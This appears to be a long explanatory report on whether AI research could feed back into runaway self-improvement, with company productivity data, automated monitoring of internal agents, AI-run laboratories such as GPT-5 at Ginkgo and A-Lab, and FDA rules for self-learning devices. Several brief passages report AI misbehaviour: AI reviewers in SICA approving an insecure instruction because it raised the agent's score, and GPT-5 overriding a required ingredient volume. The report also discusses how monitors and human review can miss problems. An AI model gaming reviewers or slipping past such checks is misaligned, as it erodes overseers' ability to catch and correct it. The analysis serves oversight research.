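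*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out several opposing conclusions that people have drawn about φ from history. One is that self-improvement would fizzle, as suggested by the many computing problems in which each equal step in performance needs many times more computing power. Another, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is based on the world economy, which has grown about exponentially for decades even though people constantly reinvest their inventions in making more inventions. Yudkowsky argues for faster growth, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, while an AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms. None of this history measures φ for AI research, so the argument has moved towards data from the companies.

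*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the feedback into measurable parts. The first is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level. By one measure, matching the 2019 model GPT-2 took about 700 times less training computation in 2026 than in 2019.

Existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones in two ways. One is direct, since past discoveries can make the next discovery easier or harder. The other runs through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. With compute and human labour held constant, progress accelerates if

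$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{algorithms}\to\text{capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}\to\text{discovery}} > 1$$

Each ε is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found a direct effect well below 1, since ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution would have to raise the total to at least 1 to keep percentage growth from slowing.

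For the same reason, full automation of research would not guarantee an explosion. Even if machines did all the work, each discovery could still be harder to make than the one before. Progress could also accelerate while people still do part of the work.

### Gain, delay, closure and a hardening frontier

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the practical steps between a model's contribution and a better successor. His model has four main quantities:

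- *Gain* (*a*) is how much a more capable AI would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- *Closure* (χ) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review, training and deployment. People can remain part of a process with high closure if they assess and use the AI's work efficiently.
- *Frontier hardening* (σ) is how quickly further improvement becomes more difficult as capability rises.
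- *Delay* (τ) is the time before an improvement returns as greater research productivity.

The first three determine what Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Below 1, its effect dies away. In one of his examples, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and *a* is 3. For each further 0.01 of capability, research productivity changes as follows:

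| Present capability | Added by AI's help | Lost to harder problems | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.74 |

The feedback starts below the threshold, rises above it for a while as closure increases, and falls below it again as the easy discoveries run out. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another period above the threshold.

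Burtsev then places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 on this scale and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, the transition from one to the other takes 72 years in his model. It takes 53 years with a gain of 0.5, which never reaches the threshold, 12 years with a gain of 3, and less than six months with a gain of 15. He says that these are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or the hardening of the frontier. They still show that moderate uncertainty about feedback leads to enormous uncertainty about timing.

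The delay limits how fast the process can run away. However many researchers and chips a company adds, the effect of a small improvement cannot grow faster than ln(ℛ)/τ, where ℛ is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. If ℛ is 1.5, the effect takes at least ten months to double with a delay of six months, and at least 20 months with a delay of a year.

The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much a delay can help people control a process. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. According to Yudkowsky, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same multiplication. Enrico Fermi also understood the physics well enough to predict when the reaction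 would sustain itself, and he had a rod that could stop it. AI developers have a delay while they train and test a successor, but they have no comparable theory. Changes to prompts, tools and code need no new training run, so the delay for them is much shorter.

Burtsev's results give two reasons why a company might not notice that feedback has become self-amplifying. First, just above the threshold, improvements grow so slowly that the process looks like ordinary progress, while fast progress may simply come from spending more on chips. Second, a company might look only at its own feedback and miss what it gets from competitors. Suppose that at each of two companies an improvement returns 0.8 of its size through that company's own research and 0.3 through the other's. Neither company passes the threshold alone, but with the other's research the total return is 1.1, which does.

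### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The companies' evidence comes from their own records and is mostly about gains in productivity. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools and fixing old bugs.

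Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is good evidence that models have improved at a well-specified task with a clear score, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. Anthropic acknowledges that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

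The evidence about judgement is much more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

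This test deliberately used moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in ordinary work, the model would give the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers chose poorly at over two thirds of such moments. Anthropic doesn't say how often they do. A model could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

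In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or collaborated with people in over 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

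The share of work that an AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If a team used to do 100 tasks without AI and adds 35 minor ones led by Claude, Claude leads 26% of the total, even though the original 100 take as long as before.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. This figure measures the agents' running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

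The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. It aims to have a more capable "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

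### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times in its own survey of technical workers. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

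Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to estimate how close the feedback is to sustaining acceleration by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, so doubling research effort should eventually double efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

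Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' output. A fourfold productivity gain over those 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain. So even if Anthropic's staff judged their own productivity correctly, the feedback was too weak over this period.

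This is the best available evidence against a runaway process, but its margin is smaller than it looks. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues used the low end. If progress is tenfold and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below their estimate of the current effect. But if AI has only doubled researchers' output, the effect is about 4% a point, below either threshold. Companies have also been spending more computation on AI research assistants. If this makes total research effort grow faster without speeding up algorithmic progress, the threshold rises. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

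Other results suggest that models are far from doing research alone. According to the companies' reports, recent models outperform people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave AI four research projects to carry out autonomously and found weaknesses in both its research taste and its execution.

Improvement can also be rapid at first and then stop. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect models to help most where answers are easy to check, but these areas, which include the one with the 52-fold speed-up, may be the first to run out of room for improvement.

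In 2025 METR asked experts for the chance that growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20%, while experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, so both can be reasonable, but Clark's implies a much faster change in how companies do research.

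### Amdahl's law

Even a very large improvement in one part of a job may have a modest effect on the whole. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up *S* when a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can make 80 of those hours of work go ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of five.

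This helps explain why large gains on particular tasks have come with smaller gains in overall output. It also shows that a speed-up differs from an acceleration. A company that works 3.6 times faster makes 3.6 times as much progress each year, but its progress accelerates only if the next model increases that number.

The law's limit holds only while AI cannot help with the remaining 20 hours. If the next model can help with half of them, the limit doubles to ten. Researchers can also reorganise their work, for example by running many cheap experiments and spending less time choosing the best one. Anthropic therefore argues that research could speed up greatly even if Claude never acquires good research taste. It thinks most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible, though such work is also the part of research that Anthropic's models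 do best.

### Compute, data or human judgement

The work that remains slow falls mainly into three groups, and they may not limit progress for equally long.

Computing power looks like the most durable limit. A model can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but training the test model may take days on scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing more informative experiments, but nobody knows how much more. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, and their results were inconclusive.

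There is a further problem if the best new algorithms work only at large scale, as research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) suggests many have. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the amount of training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100. Raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. But developers may have found large-scale algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year. Automated researchers with a fixed supply might look for methods that suit it.

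The formula may understate the importance of data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better filtering and the tasks companies create for later training. Filtering web text seems to give a one-time gain. Models can help to design new training tasks, at least where a program can check the answers, but they can't produce facts about the physical world this way, which require experiments.

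Human judgement is probably the least durable limit on speed. Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste after lacking it for a time, as happened with explaining jokes. Its 64% result gives weak support to this view, and the 20% result shows how much is still missing. People use judgement both to find promising ideas and to decide whether a new model is what they wanted. A company could hand the first task to models because they do it better. If it hands over the second, people lose part of their control even if the models judge well.

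### When review becomes the slow part

Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck, because engineers can now produce code faster than their colleagues can read it. In the 100-hour example, suppose people spend the fixed 20 hours on review. Halving that would originally have shortened the project by 10%. Once AI has reduced the other 80 hours of work to eight, the same cut shortens the project by 36%. So each improvement in the models makes human review a larger share of the project's time, even if the review takes no longer than before and is just as valuable.

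In Burtsev's terms, careful review lowers closure and lengthens the delay. Both effects slow any runaway process, which may be a good reason to keep the review, but a company competing with others will mostly notice the lost time.

At Anthropic, an automated version of Claude now checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they merge. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so adding the reviewer clearly helps. The test provides much less evidence about whether it could replace people, because it didn't include bugs that the engineers had caught.

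People review even less of what the agents do while they work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took place. It examined over a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checked the records afterwards and flagged around 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

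No staff could read all those records, so some automatic selection is unavoidable, and its quality determines what people can discover. If 1% of the flagged records contained a serious problem, that would be 1,000 a week, and people would see at most 50 of them. If only ten did, and the system ranked them correctly, people could see every one. Nobody can tell which situation is the real one from the number of cases that reach a person. To find out, the company would also have to give people a random sample of the other records, including some that the system never flagged.

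A model that checks another model may also repeat its mistakes. The AI reviewers in SICA approved an insecure instruction because it raised the agent's score, and a reviewer trained from the same starting model as the model it checks may share its hidden traits. A reviewer from another company might make different errors, but it could also make the same ones. Outside evaluators can help too. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees.

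People also need to understand the work well enough to judge what a reviewer tells them. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Losing that understanding also makes changes harder to reverse. A company can go back to an earlier model by loading its weights, but that does not undo the code the later model wrote for training, testing and monitoring. If people suspect that code, they have to find and replace the faulty parts, and they may need another model's help.

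Strengthening these checks only once AI can do all the research would probably be too late. METR criticised Anthropic's risk argument for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures that would give earlier warning, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computation, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies already report how much code their models write, but it would be more useful to know whether each new model makes the next one easier to build than the last.

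## AI-run laboratories and other systems that gather their own measurements

New facts about the physical world have to come from measurements. Until recently, people decided which measurements to make, but some developers now let AI systems decide.

### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will soon have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Human data also can't contain theorems or medicines that nobody has discovered yet. A fixed method of generating artificial data doesn't help for long, because the model outgrows it. A system that learns from its own actions can attempt harder things as it improves, so its data improves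 too.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated another 100 million by working with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also want to change the training signal. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the system can't learn to prefer ideas that the expert underrates. They would instead reward the system for measured results, such as the strength of a new material or a user's resting heart rate. Somebody still has to choose what to measure, so they suggest a reward function that combines measurements to suit the user's goal and changes in response to the user's feedback. They think people could correct a bad reward this way before it did serious harm, though they admit this isn't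 guaranteed. The GPT-4o update is a reason for caution, because users' feedback was part of what went wrong.

AlphaProof is also an unusually favourable example, because its proof checker gave feedback more quickly, cheaply and reliably than a laboratory does.

### How an automated laboratory chooses its next experiment

An automated laboratory works in a closed loop:

1. A model proposes a batch of experiments.
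2. Software checks that the equipment can carry them out and turns them into instructions for robots.
3. The robots prepare the samples, and instruments measure the results.
4. The model, or a separate program, interprets the measurements and revises its picture of what works.
5. The model uses the revised picture to choose the next batch.

One standard rule for the last step is to choose the experiment with the greatest *expected improvement*. If *y\** is the best result so far and *y*(*x*) is the uncertain result of experiment *x*, then

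$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; y(x) - y^{*})\right]$$

Suppose the best mixture so far yields 3.0 grams of a product. Mixture A will certainly yield 3.1 grams, and mixture B is equally likely to yield 2.0 or 4.0. B's average yield is lower than A's, but its expected improvement is 0.5 grams, compared with 0.1 for A, because the laboratory can discard a mixture that does worse than the current best.

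Another rule is to choose the experiment that will probably teach the system most:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(\theta \mid y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the unknown facts and *H* measures uncertainty about them in bits. If one of eight ingredients is contaminated and all are equally suspect, replacing one ingredient and repeating the reaction gives an expected 0.54 bits of information. Replacing four at once gives one bit. Halving the list each time finds the contaminated ingredient in three experiments, while testing the ingredients one by one takes 4.4 on average.

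Both rules depend on the system's existing estimates, so its data is not a neutral sample of the world. A laboratory system can't change chemistry the way the news site described earlier changed its readers' behaviour, but it does choose which parts of chemistry to measure. If a faulty measurement makes a good mixture look bad, a system searching for improvements may never test that mixture again. Repeating each test several times reduces this risk.

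### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Their joint paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an attempt to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins without living cells by combining a DNA template with *lysate*, the molecular machinery extracted from broken-up bacteria, and many other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can use its brightness to estimate how much the reaction has made.

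GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times and held control reactions and samples with known amounts of the protein. A validation program checked the layout, the volumes and the availability of each ingredient. The robots then filled the plates and usually incubated them for 20 hours before measuring the glow. GPT-5 received the results as data files, analysed them, wrote notebook entries about its findings and designed the next round.

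| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started with no example reactions; staff reformulated ingredients that the robots dispensed inaccurately |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began to add ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Staff improved the lysate and DNA template and gave GPT-5 web access, analysis software, fuller data and the paper describing the previous record |
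| 4 | 62 | Much the same approach as in round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | Staff selected designs with a scoring guide written by human experts |

These rounds covered 29,527 mixtures by the paper's count, and the whole six-month project covered 36,000 on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

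It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. Multiplying the cost per gram by the yield gives about $1,680 per litre for the earlier mixture and $1,280 for the new one. More than 80% of that saving came from using less lysate and DNA. The robots normally put the same amounts of both into every reaction, so GPT-5 wasn't choosing those amounts. It did find cheaper combinations of the other ingredients. The yield rose even with less lysate, but the staff's better lysate and DNA template probably contributed to that. Smith and colleagues took the figures for the earlier record from the paper that reported it, and they didn't report a comparison with a conventional search algorithm on the same robots.

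The result may also hold for only some proteins. When the researchers used one of the improved mixtures to make 12 other proteins, they detected nine, six of them in useful amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still has to be extended to other proteins and that people had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedure. Ginkgo Bioworks nevertheless began selling the improved mixture.

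People set tight limits on the mixtures GPT-5 could try, though nobody could have predicted which ones it would choose. It could use only ingredients that staff had stocked, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that controlled the robots. The team couldn't buy most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested, so those never entered the experiment.

The bounds did not prevent every error. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. The team then added a check for this. In another design, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only glucose and ribose, which can't make protein. Smith and colleagues found these two flawed plates among 480, both after the robots had run them. Both faults were easy to notice, so the count is better evidence about obvious errors than about subtle ones.

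The team also had another language model act as a senior scientist and score the designs before the robots ran them. Its scores were a less reliable guide to the designs' quality than the measurements, at least for this task. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without any scoring.

GPT-5 learned by reading its earlier results. Smith and colleagues say the laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning, which would store what a model learns in its weights. People could then no longer read the model's notes to find out what it had learned.

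### The dispute over A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, relied on a measurement that is much harder to interpret than the glow of a protein. In 2023 its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 new materials that computers had predicted. Robots mixed and heated powders and then took an X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. An algorithm judged from the pattern whether the robots had made the intended material, and changed the recipe if they had not.

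In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these results and two more successes that had needed human help, and concluded that none of the 43 materials was new.

The most common problem was that the computer predictions did not account for disorder. They gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. The disordered version may be a well-known material, and its diffraction pattern can be almost the same as that of the predicted one. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

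Critics also objected to how the laboratory tested its claims. A diffraction pattern that matches the predicted material well is weak evidence of a discovery if known materials would explain it equally well, so researchers have to rule those out first. The automated fitting of these patterns was not yet reliable enough to do that.

A-Lab's developers have withdrawn their claim of novelty. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". But they defended most of the identifications. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and found that the platform had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases, with the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The two groups still disagree about what many of the powders were.

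For oversight, how soon errors are found is as important as their number. The critique appeared 99 days after the original paper. If A-Lab had run continuously at its reported rate, it could have recorded about 240 more successes in that time. A false success is a particular problem in a closed loop because the laboratory stops working on that material and moves on to the next.

### The Genesis Mission

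The United States government plans to connect such laboratories on a national scale. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (24 November 2025) told the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and equipment for automated experiments. AI agents are to explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate research procedures. TechInformed reported that the White House called the system a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform".

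The order asked the department to review the robotic facilities at its laboratories within 240 days. It also asked the department to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one national research challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

By late 2026 the Genesis Mission consisted mainly of separate projects. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), there were 297 in the first year, and 12 of them received a further $159 million in October. In one of those, several national laboratories will develop a shared AI platform to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously.

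The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) helps lead a network of four laboratories that will give scientists access to shared robots and data analysis. PNNL expects the Genesis Mission's connected instruments, part of infrastructure that is still unfinished, to compress years of work into months, weeks or even hours. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the mission's official goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. In the interview, the mission's director, Darío Gil, also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

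The order's extensive security requirements cover classified data, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. Gil told FedScoop that teams were already using AI both to attack the system and to defend it (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). These measures mainly address intruders. The order doesn't require independent checks of the conclusions agents draw from experiments, and the topics it lists for the annual report to the president don't include security incidents or errors by AI systems.

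LawAI, a legal research group, sees the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of *dual-use* research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The need is most pressing in biotechnology, one of the mission's priority areas. Discussing its work with Ginkgo, OpenAI similarly said that a model that can improve laboratory procedures has implications for biosecurity, and that it assesses these under its own safety framework.

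### Vehicle fleets

A system can gather data continuously but change only when people update it. Tesla's cars, for example, record their surroundings as people drive and send some of the recordings to the company. Engineers train new driving software on these recordings, test it, and send it to the cars as a numbered version. The software in each car stays the same between releases. When investigators find a fault, they can tell which cars have it, and the company can replace the software in all of them. The fleet still has a feedback loop, because the current software affects how the cars drive and therefore what they record, but people decide when to use the recordings to change the software. An automated laboratory that acts on each result has fewer pauses for people to make such decisions. GPT-5's rounds at Ginkgo were in between, since staff made changes between several of them.

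### Whether measurement slows self-improvement

Silver and Sutton suggest that physical experience may provide "a natural brake" on self-improvement. A new drug needs trials no matter how quickly an AI system designs it. People can also inspect parts of the experimental process, such as the stockroom, the validation program and the instruments. If this argument is right, systems that depend on physical data should improve more slowly than those that learn from software alone, and people should catch more of their mistakes.

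The Ginkgo project supports the prediction about speed, but less strongly than its length suggests. The project took six months, but its six 20-hour incubations add up to only five days. Most of the time went on other work, including working through hundreds of plates and improving the ingredients, and better automation could remove much of that time. Incubation would then set the limit, by Amdahl's law, but five days for six rounds of research is not very slow. A laboratory can also run thousands of experiments in parallel during one incubation.

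Waiting for measurements slows learning much more when an effect takes years to appear. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that greater intelligence can't reveal "what a drug does over decades of use". Simulation can reduce some of the waiting. One Genesis project, led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a *digital twin* of a fusion device, a detailed simulation in which researchers can test ways of running the device. A system can experiment on a twin as fast as computers allow, but it will also learn any mistakes in the simulation.

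A larger gap in the argument is that physical measurement slows only the research that needs it. A model that writes training code or proves theorems doesn't have to wait for a laboratory, and AlphaProof generated its 100 million proofs without one. The need for measurement may therefore delay new medicines a lot while hardly delaying a better successor model. Physical experiments could eventually speed up AI research, since AI developers are short of chips and the Genesis Mission's priorities include semiconductors.

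### Whether instruments give a system too much reach

The opposing argument is that a system in charge of instruments can affect the world directly, and that people find it harder to check data the system has gathered itself. Silver and Sutton accept part of this, saying that agents acting autonomously over long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. If the argument is right, a fault or a break-in will do more damage as a system controls more equipment, and errors in its measurements will last longer.

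Neither the Ginkgo project nor A-Lab is an example of an AI system using laboratory equipment to cause harm, so neither tests the prediction about damage. GPT-5 could only choose, from an approved list, what went into wells that each held 20 millionths of a litre. The designers chose these limits, and other designers may be less strict. Conitzer argues that people would still need to secure the autonomous laboratories they are now building even if future AI remains mostly digital and reaches the physical world only through existing connections. Security matters more on a shared national platform, because one compromised account or agent might reach equipment at several sites. Some safety researchers would go further and deny learning systems the power to act at all.

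At Ginkgo, every plate contained known amounts of the protein in columns that GPT-5 couldn't use, which gave the measurement a reference point outside the model's control. People also repeated the most promising reactions by hand. A-Lab had no comparably simple reference for whether a material was new, and its errors got into a published paper. An automated laboratory is therefore easier to oversee when its instruments measure the goal almost directly. When a program has to interpret the measurement, people need to check the interpretation separately.

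They can do that only if the original measurements still exist. Leeman and colleagues could dispute A-Lab's claims because they had its diffraction patterns. Some instruments in the Genesis Mission produce far more data than anyone could examine this way. AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence* describes an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California that will fire up to a million pulses a second and could produce zettabytes of raw data a year, where one zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Storing all of it would be impractical, so software has to select what to keep. If an AI system makes that selection and also draws the conclusions, a later critic may have only the data the system selected as important. Keeping a random sample of the raw measurements, chosen by a separate program, would at least let people look for what the system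 missed.

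## Rules for systems that keep learning after approval

OpenAI and Ginkgo set their own limits on what GPT-5 could do in the laboratory. Some products also need a regulator's approval before anyone may sell them. The regulator usually bases its approval on tests of one version. If the product keeps learning after those tests, people end up using a version the regulator never examined.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer describe future changes, and the tests for them, in its original application. The FDA then approves them together with the device. This is a compromise between banning learning after approval, which would deny users the improvements, and reviewing every update, which would keep a device that changed daily under review nearly all the time.

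### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) explains that a *locked* algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm keeps learning from the data it receives in use, which makes it a self-learning system.

A manufacturer can retrain a locked algorithm and release it as a new version, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. That rule suited products that rarely changed. In April 2019 the FDA proposed a different approach for software that learns. Until then it had authorised only locked algorithms, according to Hogan Lovells' *An Intelligent Approach for Regulating Medical Device AI* (2019).

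The FDA began approving changes in advance as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to do so.

### What a change plan contains

The document that a manufacturer submits is called a *predetermined change control plan*. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it should have three parts:

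- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device should reach. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether all devices will change in the same way or adapt to individual hospitals or patients.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the criteria that a new version must meet.
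- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and sets out how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same structure.

The manufacturer must never use the test data in training, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will monitor an updated device, how it will notice worse results in particular patient groups, and whether it has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

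A plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes, and the manufacturer must be able to test each one. The device must also keep its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. In the notation of Pu and colleagues, the learned policy *h* can change under the plan, but the update function *U* stays fixed until the FDA has reviewed a new one. So a plan can cover a self-learning device, but not one that revises how it learns.

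### A change inside the plan and one outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer of them, and its *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

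The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show a sensitivity above 88%. If the new version detects 895 of 1,000 test emergencies, its measured sensitivity is 89.5%, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 87.6%, so the version fails. If it detects 1,790 of 2,000, the measured sensitivity is the same but the lower bound is 88.2%, so the version passes, provided false alarms have fallen enough. The manufacturer can then release it, update the labelling and inform users without a new application.

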